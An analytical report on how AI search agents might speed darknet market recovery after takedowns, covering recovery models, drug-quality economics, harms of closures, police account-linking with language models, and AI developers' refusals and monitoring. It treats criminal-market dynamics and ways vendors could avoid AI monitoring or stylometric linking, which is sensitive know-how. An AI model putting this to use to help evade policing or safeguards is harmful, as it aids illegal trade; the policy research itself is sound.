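Instant search saves two days in every row, so the percentage saved depends on how long the recovery takes. The 22 percent figure uses the nine-day average from ElBahrawy and colleagues, which does not measure a return to the old level of sales. The longer recoveries are therefore a better guide to how much sooner sales would return to that level.

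Two days is an assumption, but the aftermath of Evolution's exit scam suggests it is about right. Eschenbaum and Liebert judged from a quick look at forum posts that traders took two to three days to start noticing the scam and then quickly moved to other markets. The prices of vendors who moved to Agora took 12 to 13 weeks to recover. If the two to three days count as search, search took 2 to 4 percent of those vendors' recovery time. This estimate is generous, since noticing that a market is failing is different from finding another one.

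Many users in the Bitcoin data may have moved almost immediately, even though the main destination's share of trade took about six days to level off. Each point on ElBahrawy and colleagues' chart covers a week of trade. If that is the week leading up to each date, the share would take seven days to level off even if everyone moved at once, so the six days may not reflect a longer search. Users also had few serious options to compare. Leaving out Russian-language markets, the main destination was always one of the three markets that already shared the most users with the closed market.

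### From days to lost sales

To turn time into money, let *d* be the share of normal daily sales that disappears at first. Let τ (tau) be the time constant, which is how long the loss takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its initial size. If the loss shrinks by the same percentage each day, the total lost is:

*d* × τ × normal daily sales

Suppose a takedown removes half of all sales, the time constant is 20 days, and normal sales are $300,000 a day. The trade loses $3.0 million, equal to ten days of normal sales. After 60 days, sales are within 2.5 percent of normal, which roughly matches the 60-day recovery in the table. If agents cut the time constant to 18 days, the loss falls to $2.7 million.

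That $300,000 saving assumes that agents shorten every part of the recovery by 10 percent, or six days in total. If agents save only the two days of search, and that reduction is spread evenly over the recovery, the time constant falls to about 19.3 days and the trade loses $2.9 million, a saving of only $100,000.

Saving the same two days prevents more lost sales if they all come at the start, when all the displaced trade is still missing. Suppose displaced users buy and sell nothing for two days, and sales then recover with a time constant of 20 days. The trade loses $300,000 during the pause and $3.0 million afterwards. Instant search would remove the pause, and with it 9 percent of the total loss, even though it would shorten the recovery by only about 3 percent.

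Faster search matters less when recovery is slower, even on this measure. Bitcoin payments fell by about 60 percent after the AlphaBay and Hansa closures and took about six months to recover, which implies a time constant of about 60 days. With the same daily sales and two-day pause, the loss is $11.2 million, and instant search saves $360,000, or 3 percent of it.

The assumed $300,000 a day is about equal to Silk Road's daily sales when it closed. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam Amid Increasingly Unstable Western Darknet Marketplace* reports that users deposited an average of $230,000 a day in bitcoin on Abacus between 1 and 27 June 2025. TRM Labs estimates that Monero typically makes up two thirds to three quarters of a market's total volume, so Abacus's total deposits may have been $700,000 to $900,000 a day. Larger daily sales raise the model's dollar amounts but not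 its percentages.

The model probably overstates the sales lost to a short pause, because it counts postponed purchases as lost. If a buyer waits two days and then places the same order, the trade loses nothing. The model may also understate the total loss, because it assumes that sales start to recover as soon as the pause ends. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that reviews kept falling for nine weeks after Operation Onymous. If recovery starts that late, two days of search account for an even smaller share of the loss.

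### Overlapping steps, faster checking and fake pages

The formula assumes that people finish each step before starting the next. In practice, a vendor might wait ten days to see whom police arrest and spend two of those days looking for a new market. Instant search would then save no time, because the vendor would still wait ten days. It would also save no time for anyone who already has an account on another market.

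Buyers and vendors also wait for each other. If agents bring buyers to a new market on the first day but most vendors take two weeks to list their goods, buyers will find little to buy. Sales recover at the pace of the slower group, which is probably the vendors, since they have more to do.

Agents would save more time if they also checked markets faster. Suppose the 60 days include two days of search, ten of checking and 48 of everything else. If agents search ten times faster and check twice as fast, recovery takes 0.2 + 5 + 48 = 53.2 days, a saving of 11 percent. Five of the 6.8 days saved come from checking. Agents' ability to judge a market therefore matters more than their search speed, and judging is currently their weakest skill.

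If AI makes convincing fake pages easier to make, checking might take 12 days instead of ten. That would more than cancel the 1.8 days that users save when agents search ten times faster.

Relying on an agent could also lead more users to join fake markets. Suppose each mistake sets a user back nine days, because they lose a deposit and have to start again. If agents save 1.8 days of search but raise the chance of a mistake by 20 percentage points, the average user saves no time. Nobody has measured how many fake markets AI produces or how often agents fall for them. TRM Labs reports that most new Western markets are low-effort sites, built from scripts and full of security flaws, set up only to make a quick profit before they disappear. It does not say that AI built them. A user who picks a new market quickly therefore already has a good chance of picking a bad one.

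### What cheaper search does to quality

So far, the model assumes that faster search benefits the trade as long as the results are accurate. Economic theory suggests that faster search can also make sellers less honest. The main example is *A Search-Theoretic Model of the Retail Market for Illicit Drugs* (Galenianos, Pacula and Persico, 2012), which describes street buyers looking for reliable sellers.

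In the model, which the 2009 working paper sets out in full, a buyer has a fixed sum to spend on drugs. Trying an unfamiliar seller has a search cost, which includes the risk of meeting an undercover police officer. The seller can secretly dilute the drugs, and the buyer learns their quality only after using them. If the quality is good enough, the buyer returns to that seller without searching again. The relationship lasts until something such as an arrest ends it, or until the buyer tries a better seller while the regular one is unavailable.

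Each seller can therefore make money either by selling good drugs at a lower profit per sale and keeping customers, or by selling a worthless product once to each new customer. Galenianos and colleagues prove that some sellers choose the second option only if search costs are low enough, and show that once there are such sellers, average quality falls as search costs fall further. When buyers can easily try someone else, they become pickier and stop returning to sellers of mediocre drugs. Some of those sellers then cheat instead of improving their drugs to keep customers.

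Cheating of this kind was common in the street trade. Galenianos and colleagues examined undercover purchases worth up to $100 in 1983 dollars, most of them made by the US Drug Enforcement Administration. About 10 percent of the heroin purchases contained 2 percent heroin or less. These cost $53 on average, compared with $57 for the rest, so buyers could hardly identify them by price.

Galenianos and Gavazza (2017), in *A Structural Model of the Retail Market for Illicit Drugs*, fitted a related model to US data on crack cocaine from 2001 to 2003. They estimated that a buyer met a new seller about every 24 days and that a relationship with a regular seller lasted about 41 days before something outside the buyer's control ended it. They then simulated a market in which penalties cost sellers 15 percent less. The number of sellers rose by about 30 percent, and buyers met new ones more often.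 The share of sellers offering worthless drugs rose from 16 to 27 percent and average quality fell by 13 percent, mainly because relationships became shorter, which made loyal customers less valuable.

The result changes if buyers can see quality before they pay. When Galenianos and Gavazza simulated this kind of market, worthless drugs disappeared, average quality rose by about 20 percent and total consumption rose by about 12 percent. They note that in such a market, meeting sellers more often increases competition and improves what buyers get.

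An AI search agent might therefore encourage cheating if it only finds more vendors, but it should discourage it if it also shows which ones are reliable. Buyers on a working darknet market are closer to the second case because they can read reviews. In Janetos and Tilly's *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), buyers judge a seller by the rating and the number of sales together. A takedown removes both, so buyers on the next market may know little more than street buyers do until new reviews accumulate.

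An agent is unlikely to learn much about which new vendors to trust by comparing their prices. Eschenbaum and Liebert compared the early prices of vendors who later earned high ratings with those of vendors who later earned low ratings and found no consistent difference.

These models compare markets that have already settled, so they do not directly predict what happens in the weeks after a takedown. Galenianos and Gavazza also leave out word of mouth, which displaced users rely on heavily. Galenianos and colleagues raise the possibility that easier search may attract new buyers, in which case sales could recover sooner even if drug quality falls.

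### When a faster move backfires

Faster search shortens recovery only if the next market has the capacity to register users sooner. Suppose 10,000 users want to join a market that can register 1,000 a day. Whether they all arrive on the first day or over five days, the last of them registers on the tenth day. If the rush crashes the site, faster search lengthens the recovery.

Black Market Reloaded closed in 2013 because more people were finding it than its operators wanted to take on. It had already taken in many Silk Road users when Sheep Marketplace closed, and its operator, known as Backopy, then decided to shut it down. According to International Business Times, the market had 30,755 registered users, and Backopy said that Tor "can't hold another wave of refugees". CoinDesk's *Users Track $100 Million in Stolen Bitcoin After Sheep Marketplace Hack* reports that heavy load on the servers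 had caused errors, and that Silk Road 2.0 also suspended new registrations. Ormsby's *Darkest Markets* gives a different reason for the closure, which is that the operators did not want the scrutiny that new members would bring.

Newcomers to Hansa also had to wait when police closed registration for a few days. The head of the Dutch team told KrebsOnSecurity that she had read about a user who sold a Hansa account for $40 about five minutes before registration reopened. The buyer had evidently already found the market and only needed an account.

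A sudden rush can also tempt operators to steal the payments they hold. Suppose users deposit $230,000 a day, and the market holds each payment for ten days and charges 5 percent commission. It then holds $2.3 million at any time and earns $11,500 a day, so the operators could steal 200 days' earnings. If deposits double permanently, the commission doubles too, and the theft is still worth 200 days of it. But if the operators expect the surge to end soon, they can steal $4.6 million, or 400 days of their normal commission. By this reasoning, a short rush is more tempting than lasting growth, and agents that moved everyone in the first few days would make the rush sharper.

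Abacus seems to fit this pattern. Its bitcoin sales reached a record $6.3 million in June 2025 as Archetyp's users arrived. After users began reporting problems with withdrawals, deposits averaged only $13,000 a day from 28 June to 10 July. The administrator blamed the withdrawal problems on the influx of users and an attack on the site. TRM Labs considers an exit scam likely, but suspects the operators' main motive was fear of becoming the next police target. It does not rule out a secret police seizure.

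But many markets survive a surge. TRM Labs reports that Abacus's volume rose by 20 percent after another market, ASAP, closed voluntarily in July 2023, and Abacus stayed open for two more years. Agora took in many of Evolution's vendors in March 2015 and stayed open until August. Its operators announced the closure in advance, and Eschenbaum and Liebert mention no theft. The 2025 surge may have ended differently because of its size, or because Abacus's operators were more willing to leave after four years.

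Moving quickly is most dangerous for vendors if police secretly run the next market. Suppose 2,000 displaced vendors plan to join such a market, and police reveal the operation after 15 days, as they did with Hansa. If the vendors arrive evenly over 30 days, 1,000 will have joined by then, and the other 1,000 can hear the news and stay away. If search agents help all of them move within two days, police can collect information on all 2,000.

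TRM Labs believes that police now prefer to close some markets without announcing it, so that users assume an exit scam and keep trading elsewhere while police gather evidence. The official notice for Nemesis Market did not appear until months after the site went offline.

Agents could also make the next takedown more damaging if they all recommend the same market. In ElBahrawy and colleagues' data, the main destination typically ended up with 27 percent of total volume. Assuming again a time constant of 20 days and total sales of $300,000 a day, the trade would lose about $1.6 million if police later closed a market of that size. If agents had raised the market's share to 50 percent, the loss would be $3.0 million. The extra $1.4 million is more than four times what instant search saved by removing the two-day pause. Nobody has tested whether agents would concentrate users like this or spread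 them out, for instance by warning that the largest market is overloaded.

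## Does a longer interruption reduce harm?

Nobody appears to have shown that keeping darknet trade down for longer reduces harm overall. Closures may push some drug dealing onto the street for two or three weeks, and a study of US overdose deaths found no clear effect in either direction. A longer interruption probably helps more with some products than with others. If AI search agents shortened recovery by a few days, the harm to society would depend on what those days of disruption would have prevented.

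### What a lost purchase is worth

Aldridge, Stevens and Barratt (2018), in *Will growth in cryptomarket drug buying increase the harms of illicit drugs?*, question the usual assumption among police and governments that growth in darknet markets can only increase the harm from drugs. They use a formula from the drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, in which total harm is the number of users, multiplied by how much each one uses, multiplied by the harm each use does. A market that attracts new users but sells them less dangerous drugs could therefore raise or lower total harm.

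The same reasoning applies in reverse to a closure. Suppose an online purchase does harm *h*ₒ on average, counting harm to the buyer and to everyone else, and the same purchase on the street does harm *h*ₛ. If a share *s* of the lost purchases moves to the street and the rest never happen, the closure reduces harm when:

*s* < *h*ₒ/*h*ₛ

If street purchases are 25 percent more harmful, a closure reduces harm as long as fewer than 80 percent of the lost purchases move to the street. If they are twice as harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. Purchases that buyers only postpone make no difference. Nobody seems to have measured *s* or the ratio of harms after a takedown, and most of the disagreement about closures comes from different guesses about these two numbers.

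The stakes are fairly small whether or not a longer interruption reduces harm. UNODC's *What is the dark web?* gives an estimate of $2.5 billion for darknet market sales in 2025, or about $48 million a week worldwide, and a takedown usually stops only part of that.

### Street crime after closures

The most direct evidence on *s* comes from US police records. *Drugs on the Web, Crime in the Streets* (Zambiasi, 2022) found that marijuana-related crimes rose by about 5 percent in the days after large darknet markets closed and returned to their earlier level within 18 days. It found no detectable change in thefts, assaults, homicides or prostitution.

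Zambiasi (2020), a working paper with the same main title, describes the method. It uses daily crime counts from town and city police forces that reported in every month from 2010 to 2016. Zambiasi fitted one smooth curve to the counts for the 30 days before each closure and another to the counts for the 30 days after, allowing for the day of the week. The estimated effect is the gap between the two curves on the day of the closure. This design, called a regression discontinuity, works if nothing else that affects crime tends to change on the same days.

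In the working paper, crimes involving crack rose by 9.8 percent, heroin by 6.9 percent and marijuana by 5.5 percent, and the increases generally lasted less than ten days. By Stanley's account, however, the published article found no effect on drug offences other than marijuana, so the crack and heroin results evidently were not robust.

Even the marijuana result is hard to explain by displaced buyers alone. If the global drug trade is at least 3,000 times larger than darknet sales, as Shortis and colleagues estimate, moving every online purchase to the street would add about 0.03 percent to street sales. The darknet's share of sales in the United States could be many times higher and still be far below 5 percent. Zambiasi points to a survey in which 7 to 15 percent of American drug users reported buying on the darknet, but many of them presumably also bought elsewhere, and each closure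 affected only some markets.

The working paper also covers fewer separate events than its 14 closed markets suggest, because four of them closed on the same day in Operation Onymous, leaving 11 dates. Police operations closed markets on only two of those dates. Another was New Year's Day, when crime may be unusual for reasons that controlling for the day of the week would not remove. Zambiasi reports that the results hold when closures are left out one at a time, so no single date explains them.

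Increased policing is another possible explanation, since police find most drug crimes by looking for them. Zambiasi argues that more patrols would also have turned up more thefts and assaults, but neither these nor crimes involving computers rose. This makes a general increase in policing less likely, but police could still have produced the same pattern by concentrating on drugs for two weeks.

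The finding of no effect on violence does not rule out a sizable rise in homicides, which are too rare for a precise estimate. The working paper's estimate for homicide was a rise of 11 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 27 percent. For theft, with nearly 4,000 cases a day, the range is much narrower, from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of 5 percent.

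If the 5 percent rise is real, faster recovery would slightly reduce street crime. The police forces in the working paper recorded about 550 marijuana-related crimes a day, so the rise would be about 28 extra crimes a day at first. If it faded evenly over 18 days, each closure would add about 250 crimes. If it faded over 16 days instead, each closure would add about 28 fewer.

The short duration also suggests that *s* changes over time. Bitcoin payments took about six months to recover after AlphaBay and Hansa closed, but the rise in street crime after closures typically ended within three weeks. People who still weren't buying online by then may have stopped buying, bought directly from a vendor they knew, or been too few to affect police figures.

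### Overdose deaths and other crimes

Stanley tested whether the AlphaBay and Hansa takedowns increased US overdose deaths by pushing buyers towards less reliable street drugs. The study compares trends in deaths over the 30 months before and after July 2017. The 12-month running total of deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, had been growing by 677 a month before that date, and growth then slowed to 290 a month.

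Stanley does not attribute this slowdown to the takedowns, because the same method found similar effects on dates when nothing had happened. The apparent slowdown was larger when Stanley pretended the takedowns had happened in January 2018. July 2017 produced the largest slowdown in only six of the 30 states with enough data. The epidemic was probably levelling off for other reasons, so the method would have found an effect at any date around that time.

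Stanley also reports an immediate rise of 14,822 synthetic opioid deaths, but the regression measures time from the start of 2015, so this figure is the gap between the two trend lines when extended back to that date. In July 2017 the gap was about 2,800, and most of it probably comes from fitting straight lines to a curve.

The study could easily have missed a short-lived effect. If the takedowns had caused 100 extra deaths in one month, the 12-month total, which averaged about 31,000 after the takedowns, would have risen by 0.3 percent. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a large, lasting increase in deaths than against an increase lasting a few weeks, which is the pattern one would expect from the street crime data.

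Closures might also affect crimes that have little to do with drugs. *The Impact of Darknet Market Disruption* (Srivastava and Srivastava, 2026) found fewer ransomware incidents and more human trafficking after Agora closed in 2015. Ransomware may have fallen because criminals had more trouble buying tools and stolen passwords. It is harder to see why closing a drug market would increase human trafficking.

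Both associations are weak evidence of causation because they come from a single closure. Anything else that changed in late 2015, such as new ransomware groups or better recording of trafficking cases, would look like an effect of losing Agora. Smaller markets also grew after Agora closed, so darknet trade continued. Stanley's false dates show how easily a before-and-after comparison can produce an impressive result. A stronger test would look at several closures, or compare places where many people had used Agora with places where few had.

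### What a long shortage did

A much longer interruption in drug supply did reduce harm in Australia. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* reports that fatal and non-fatal opioid overdoses fell by 67 percent when heroin became scarce there around 2001. Overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001 and stayed near that level for the next three years. New hepatitis C cases also fell, probably because fewer people were injecting.

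There was some displacement. Violent property crime rose briefly in New South Wales, perhaps because some people who injected heroin had switched to cocaine, but the benefits lasted for years.

In Australia the heroin itself was scarce, so a user who lost one dealer could not simply go to another. After a darknet takedown, vendors still have their stock and street dealers are unaffected. Prices did not rise after Onymous. The Australian case suggests that an interruption has to be severe enough and long enough for people to change their habits. If so, each extra week might achieve little at first and more later, but no darknet takedown has lasted long enough to show this.

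### The case that online markets raise harm

Supporters of takedowns argue that darknet markets give people access to dangerous drugs that would otherwise be hard to get. Shortis and colleagues cite a count of 52 psychedelic compounds on sale on the 12 largest markets in January 2016, many of them rare elsewhere. Bancroft (2022), in *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion*, reports that the psychedelic 2C-B became more common in parts of rural Scotland because people could order it online.

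Hydra, a Russian market that operated from 2015 to 2022, shows how large this trade can become when police leave it alone. According to Vital City's *A Narcotics Everything Store*, an essay by a co-author of a study of the market, Hydra took in about $1.7 billion a year. Its vendors hid packages in parks and yards and sold buyers the coordinates. About 69 percent of Russians lived in places where its vendors operated. Russian police do not appear to have tried to close Hydra, but US and German authorities eventually shut it down.

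It is harder to establish whether Hydra made Russians less healthy. *Association of Drugs for Sale on the Internet and Official Health Indicators* (Soshnikov, Bekker and colleagues, 2024) compared the drugs on offer in Russia's 85 regions in 2019 with official statistics. Regions with more opiates on Hydra had more overdose deaths, with a correlation of 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1, and more HIV cases linked to drug use, with a correlation of 0.51. Harmful drug use was less common in regions with more cannabis, with a correlation of −0.52.

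These correlations do not show that Hydra caused the deaths, because vendors would offer more opiates where more people already used them. The researchers also compared the sales data with 31 official measures, so some correlations could have arisen by chance. But the contrast between opiates and cannabis is a good reason not to treat all darknet drug sales as equally harmful.

Another worry is that people who buy drugs online may use them alone. Bancroft cites research in which some darknet buyers took ecstasy, cocaine and LSD alone. Coney, Peacock and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between cryptomarket drug purchase, social networks and adverse drug events*, raise the concern that people who use alone may have nobody to call for help.

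Deterrence is most likely to work on occasional buyers. The people who disappeared after past closures had mostly traded little, so a longer interruption might persuade more people like them to give up. Occasional buyers are probably not the people at greatest risk, though. Bancroft also concludes that most darknet buyers already had other ways to get drugs, and that the markets mainly change which drugs they can buy and how much. If that is right, many buyers who lose a market can return to an old dealer.

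### The case that they replace something worse

Opponents of takedowns argue that online markets replace a more violent trade and give buyers better information. The argument about violence has some support. In *Safer scoring?*, Barratt, Ferris and Winstock (2016) asked drug users about threats and violence when buying from different sources. Shortis and colleagues say the users reported less of both on darknet markets than offline. They also knew of no recorded case of physical violence over a darknet drug deal when they wrote.

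This is not very surprising, since the buyer and vendor never meet. The survey may also overstate the benefit, because people who buy online may already have had a safer offline supply, such as a friend. A closure increases violence only if it sends buyers to the dangerous part of the street trade.

Laboratory tests support the argument about quality. Shortis and colleagues describe an analysis of 219 samples that darknet buyers sent to a drug-checking service. The contents matched the advertisement in 90 percent of the samples, and 64 percent contained no adulterants. The samples were also much purer than those the same service had received from offline buyers. A Dutch study found a smaller difference, which was significant for only three of nine kinds of drug.

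The buyers chose which samples to send, so the 90 percent figure may not represent everything on sale. Purer drugs are not always safer. A buyer who knows a drug's strength can measure a dose more accurately, but someone used to weak street drugs could take too much.

Hydra offers some evidence that a market left alone will try to protect its customers. The Vital City essay reports that Hydra offered free online consultations with a medical professional and tested some of the drugs on sale, and argues that the constant threat of closure weakens a market's reason to invest in such measures. That makes sense, since an operator who expects to be closed soon gains little from customers' long-term loyalty. But Hydra also sold courses that taught couriers how to reduce their risks, and being left alone allowed it to reach most of the country.

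Some benefits to online buyers may leave other people no better off. In *Harms, benefits and the policing of cryptomarkets*, a reply to critics, Aldridge, Stevens and Barratt accept that these markets serve a particular group of buyers and may reproduce existing inequalities. Bancroft similarly suggests that if people with money and technical skills move online, the remaining violence may fall more heavily on those who cannot.

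*Drug Cryptomarkets in the 2020s* (Horton-Eddison, Shortis and colleagues, 2021) goes further and argues that takedowns cause markets to multiply without shrinking the trade. Markets have multiplied after takedowns, but online drug sales were growing anyway, and nobody knows how large the trade would be if police had left every market open.

### Fentanyl and stolen data

Fentanyl strengthens the case for interruption because a small error in the dose can kill. Preventing a fentanyl purchase does far more good than preventing a cannabis purchase, so an interruption can be worthwhile even if only a few buyers go without. UNODC reports that Abacus sold fentanyl, related drugs and the chemicals used to make them. Reviews do little to protect people who use drugs made from these chemicals, since they may buy from a street dealer without knowing what the drugs contain.

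However, fentanyl makes the street more dangerous for other buyers. Stanley notes that street heroin increasingly contains it, so heroin users who lose a reliable online vendor may end up taking fentanyl unknowingly. For these buyers, *h*ₛ is much larger than *h*ₒ, and a closure could do harm even if fewer than half of them moved to the street. A takedown could therefore save some opioid users while endangering others.

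The case for a longer interruption is simpler for stolen data. The harm falls on the people whose cards or identities are stolen, and there is no violent street trade for the online market to replace. Comparing quality only helps buyers find cards that are more likely to work. If all the sellers move to another website or a messaging app, a closure achieves little, but it should rarely increase harm.

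Delay also hurts the stolen-card trade more than the drug trade, because banks cancel stolen cards while drugs in storage mostly keep their value. Suppose banks cancel 3 percent of the remaining working cards each day. After a ten-day interruption, about 74 percent of a seller's cards would still work. If an AI search agent cut the interruption to eight days, about 78 percent would. Resuming two days sooner would hardly matter to a drug vendor, but it could give a card seller more working cards to sell, and more people could have money stolen from their accounts.

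## What can investigators and AI developers do to slow recovery?

Investigators can slow recovery mainly by making it risky for vendors to keep their old identities. AI developers can refuse requests and close accounts, but this probably has less effect, because lawful users ask many of the same questions and open-weight models can answer them nearly as well.

When a vendor keeps the same username and PGP key on a new market, police can add what they learn there to the evidence from the old one. A vendor who changes both loses regular customers, and the two accounts may still be linked by something else, such as writing style. As police get better at finding such links, changing identities protects vendors less.

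### How investigators link accounts

A matching PGP key is the strongest of the usual links between vendor accounts, and a matching username is weaker because impostors can copy it. Both are still useful to police, because about two thirds of the vendors whom van Wegberg and Verburgh traced to Dream Market had kept the same key and username.

If a vendor has changed both, investigators can compare the listings. In *VendorLink*, Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on listings from AlphaBay, Dream Market and Silk Road to predict which vendor wrote each one. They then used the model to measure how similar any two accounts' listings were.

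Product range complicates this comparison. A vendor might sell cannabis from one account and LSD from another, and the two sets of listings would differ even though the same person wrote them. Saxena and colleagues therefore compared the similarity between accounts A and B with the similarity among each account's own listings:

2 × sim(A, B) / (sim(A, A) + sim(B, B))

If the similarity between the accounts is 0.6, and the similarities within them are 0.7 and 0.8, the result is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. So two accounts with varied listings can still get a high score.

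In the data from those three markets, the researchers found 15 vendors who had moved and 71 possible aliases, meaning accounts with different names that may belong to the same vendor. In the data from Traderoute and Agora, they found 75 vendors who had moved and 10 possible aliases. These are leads for an investigator to check. The researchers had to treat each username as one vendor, so an impostor who copied a name would look like a vendor who had moved.

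The method also needs a fair amount of text. The model worked best with at least 20 listings per vendor, and the researchers relied on the similarity score alone for vendors with fewer. Archetyp's vendors had about five listings each when it closed. Police would therefore have little new text to compare in the first days after a vendor moved, although they could collect more as the vendor added listings.

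Forum posts are another source. In *VeriDark*, Manolache, Brad and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model could tell if the same person had written two posts. They removed PGP keys and signatures, and tested the model only on authors it had not seen in training. On posts from Agora's forum, which averaged 143 words, the model was right about 86 percent of the time. A model trained on fan fiction was right only about 68 percent of the time, so police would need to train a model on darknet forum posts.

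That 86 percent comes from a test in which half the pairs had the same author. Suppose an investigator compares one post by a new vendor with one post from each of 1,000 old accounts, only one of which is the vendor's. If the model misjudges 14 percent of both same-author and different-author pairs, it will flag about 140 unrelated accounts and will probably flag the right one. Combining many posts from each account should reduce the errors.

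Manolache and colleagues describe errors that would be common when matching vendors. Their model sometimes matched two different people because both used several exclamation marks or mentioned the same drug. Some apparent errors may have been correct matches, because one person can write under two names.

### What newer language models add

Newer models can also use what people reveal about themselves. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model summarises details from a user's posts, such as interests, location and writing habits. The system then finds the most similar profiles in a large collection, and a model picks the most likely match or none. Finally, the system estimates its confidence in each match, so that an investigator can ignore the doubtful ones.

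Recall is the share of possible matches that the system found, and precision is the share of its matches that were correct. The researchers report recall at a chosen precision, which is 99 percent in each test below.

| Test | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|
| Matching LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News | 45% |
| Matching Reddit users' earlier and later comments, at least a year apart | About 33% |
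| Matching Reddit users across film forums, using only what they said about films | 2.8% |

An older method based on structured data, such as lists of employers and programming languages, found 0.1 percent of the LinkedIn matches at the same precision.

The test with the one-year gap most closely resembles a vendor abandoning one account and opening another. But those Reddit users had often written hundreds of comments and had no reason to hide. The film test may be a better guide to listings, which mostly describe products. In that test, people who had discussed more of the same films in both places were much easier to match. Similarly, a vendor who talks a lot on forums is probably easier to trace than one who posts only listings.

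The tests also assumed that every person had a match to find, but many new vendors have never sold before. When fewer vendors are returning, a larger share of a tool's links will be wrong. Suppose a tool correctly links 40 percent of returning vendors and wrongly links 5 percent of newcomers. If 60 of the 89 Dream Market vendors with no traceable history were returning, it would make 24 correct links and one or two wrong ones. If only ten were returning, it would make four correct links and about four wrong ones.

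Lermen and colleagues did not test their system on darknet vendors, and there appears to be no published test of a current language model on vendors whose other accounts are known from court cases. Some vendors now use AI-written listings, which could also make it harder to link a vendor's accounts because they may contain less of the vendor's own style.

Even after correctly linking two accounts, police still need a payment, parcel or message that leads to a person. Linking accounts helps because a mistake on one can then identify the vendor behind all of them. Saxena (2026), in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, warns that errors in this kind of analysis can lead to wrongful accusations, which is a good reason to treat a match in writing style as a lead, not proof.

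### Arrests after a market has closed

A vendor's old records can still lead to arrest after a market has gone offline, as Operation TorNado shows. Police arrested 354 vendors and buyers in the operation between May 2025 and October 2026. Zorz reports that investigators pursued people who had traded on Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door, all of which were already offline. They also targeted forums, messaging services and single-vendor shops.

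The FBI said police had seized more than 5.7 metric tons of drugs, 209 firearms, and over $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*). The United States made 132 of the arrests and the United Kingdom made 59. The arrest count leaves out some of the disruption. For example, Finland arrested one person but carried out 159 interrogations, and police in Montenegro made no arrests but visited someone to talk.

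Police have worked in this order before, first closing the market and then working out who traded there, as Lahousse (2026) describes in *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*. After German police seized DarkMarket's servers in January 2021, Europol used the evidence to prepare files on the most important suspects, and police later arrested 150 vendors and buyers, according to Eurojust. The US Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs* reports 270 arrests in Operation RapTor, which Europol and its partners announced in 2025. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, says evidence from the Nemesis, Tor2Door, Bohemia and Kingdom markets supplied leads for RapTor. In TorNado, investigators were still pursuing traders from the same four markets.

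The published accounts of TorNado do not mention AI, though police may have used it without saying so. Zorz reports that Europol's analysts traced cryptocurrency payments. Such tracing usually involves specialised software, which is different from using a language model to link accounts.

It is also unknown whether arresting vendors slows recovery more than seizing markets does. The arrests in TorNado were spread over 18 months, so there is no single date when sales would be expected to fall. Archetyp and Abacus also closed during those months, which would hide any smaller effect of the arrests.

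Vendors in custody cannot move to another market, but the number of arrests is small. Even if all 354 people arrested had been Archetyp vendors, they would have made up only 11 percent of the market's roughly 3,200. Many were in fact buyers or had traded elsewhere.

The effect could be much larger if police targeted the vendors with the most sales. If Archetyp's sales were as concentrated as those Soska and Christin measured, about 32 vendors would have accounted for half of its trade. An FBI official said TorNado was aimed at "the big fish", but no published figures show what share of sales the arrested vendors had made. Even if police arrest the largest vendors, others could take over their customers, as happened after Operation Onymous.

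Most arrests probably come too late to affect the first recovery. Police announced TorNado's results 17 months after the Archetyp takedown, while sales have usually recovered within six months. Some arrests will have come sooner, but investigators generally need time to read the seized records, identify people and get warrants. The later arrests may do more to discourage vendors from moving to another market after the next takedown, or from using their old names when they do. But Europol's 2026 threat assessment, which Zorz cites, says criminals still move quickly to new platforms.

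### What AI developers can refuse or detect

Developers have some control over AI search agents that run on their own servers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage policies forbid using their models to trade illegal goods. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and they monitor accounts for misuse. They can close an account, and in serious cases they may tell the police.

Refusals work best when the purpose of a request is obvious. Few people have a lawful reason to ask for a heroin advertisement, so a developer can refuse these requests without inconveniencing many legitimate users. However, refusing them would barely slow recovery, because most vendors have few listings to write.

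The questions that matter more after a takedown are harder for developers to judge. A journalist, a criminologist, a police analyst and a displaced vendor could all ask, perhaps in the same words, why Archetyp closed and where its users went. An accurate answer would be the same for each. If a developer refused them all, the journalist might lose a useful research tool, while the vendor could get much of the information from a forum.

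A developer can reduce this problem by having its model answer some parts of a request and decline others. The model could explain what police announced and summarise published research, but decline to give a market's address or help someone join. That would serve most journalists and researchers. Some police work would need fuller answers, which the developer could offer to users whose identity it has checked.

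Refusals can also hinder research on linking accounts. When Lermen and colleagues used a Google model to summarise Reddit comments, it refused to summarise those of 83 users because of their content. That was a small share of the thousands of users in the study, but posts from a drug market's forum would probably cause more refusals. The researchers also withheld their agent's exact instructions to prevent misuse, since stalkers could use the same system as police.

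A developer can judge a user's purpose better by monitoring the account over time than by looking at a single question. Someone who asks about a takedown may be writing an article. If the same account then asks for help writing drug advertisements and replies to customers, the purpose is much clearer. An agent's actions provide further evidence, and the developer can block purchases or require approval for them. However, monitoring requires the developer to examine the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong.

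A developer is most likely to notice serious and active crimes, such as the data theft and extortion that Anthropic discovered. A vendor who only asks for daily summaries of public news would be much harder to notice, and could go back to reading the news themselves if Anthropic closed the account.

AI developers are likely to report users to police less often than they ban them. In 2025, OpenAI said it might refer a case to police if its reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. Many drug sales would not clearly meet that standard. But police can ask a court for a suspect's records, so a vendor who discusses business with an AI system may be creating evidence. Vendors who fear this might avoid the leading commercial agents even when the agents would answer.

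No developer appears to have published how many darknet vendors or buyers it has refused or banned, or what they did next. A count of bans alone would not show that recovery had slowed, since some banned users would have switched to another tool. The refusal rate is easier to measure in a controlled test.

### The limit set by open-weight models

These safeguards are much weaker for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot monitor their conversations with it or cut off their access. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse some requests.

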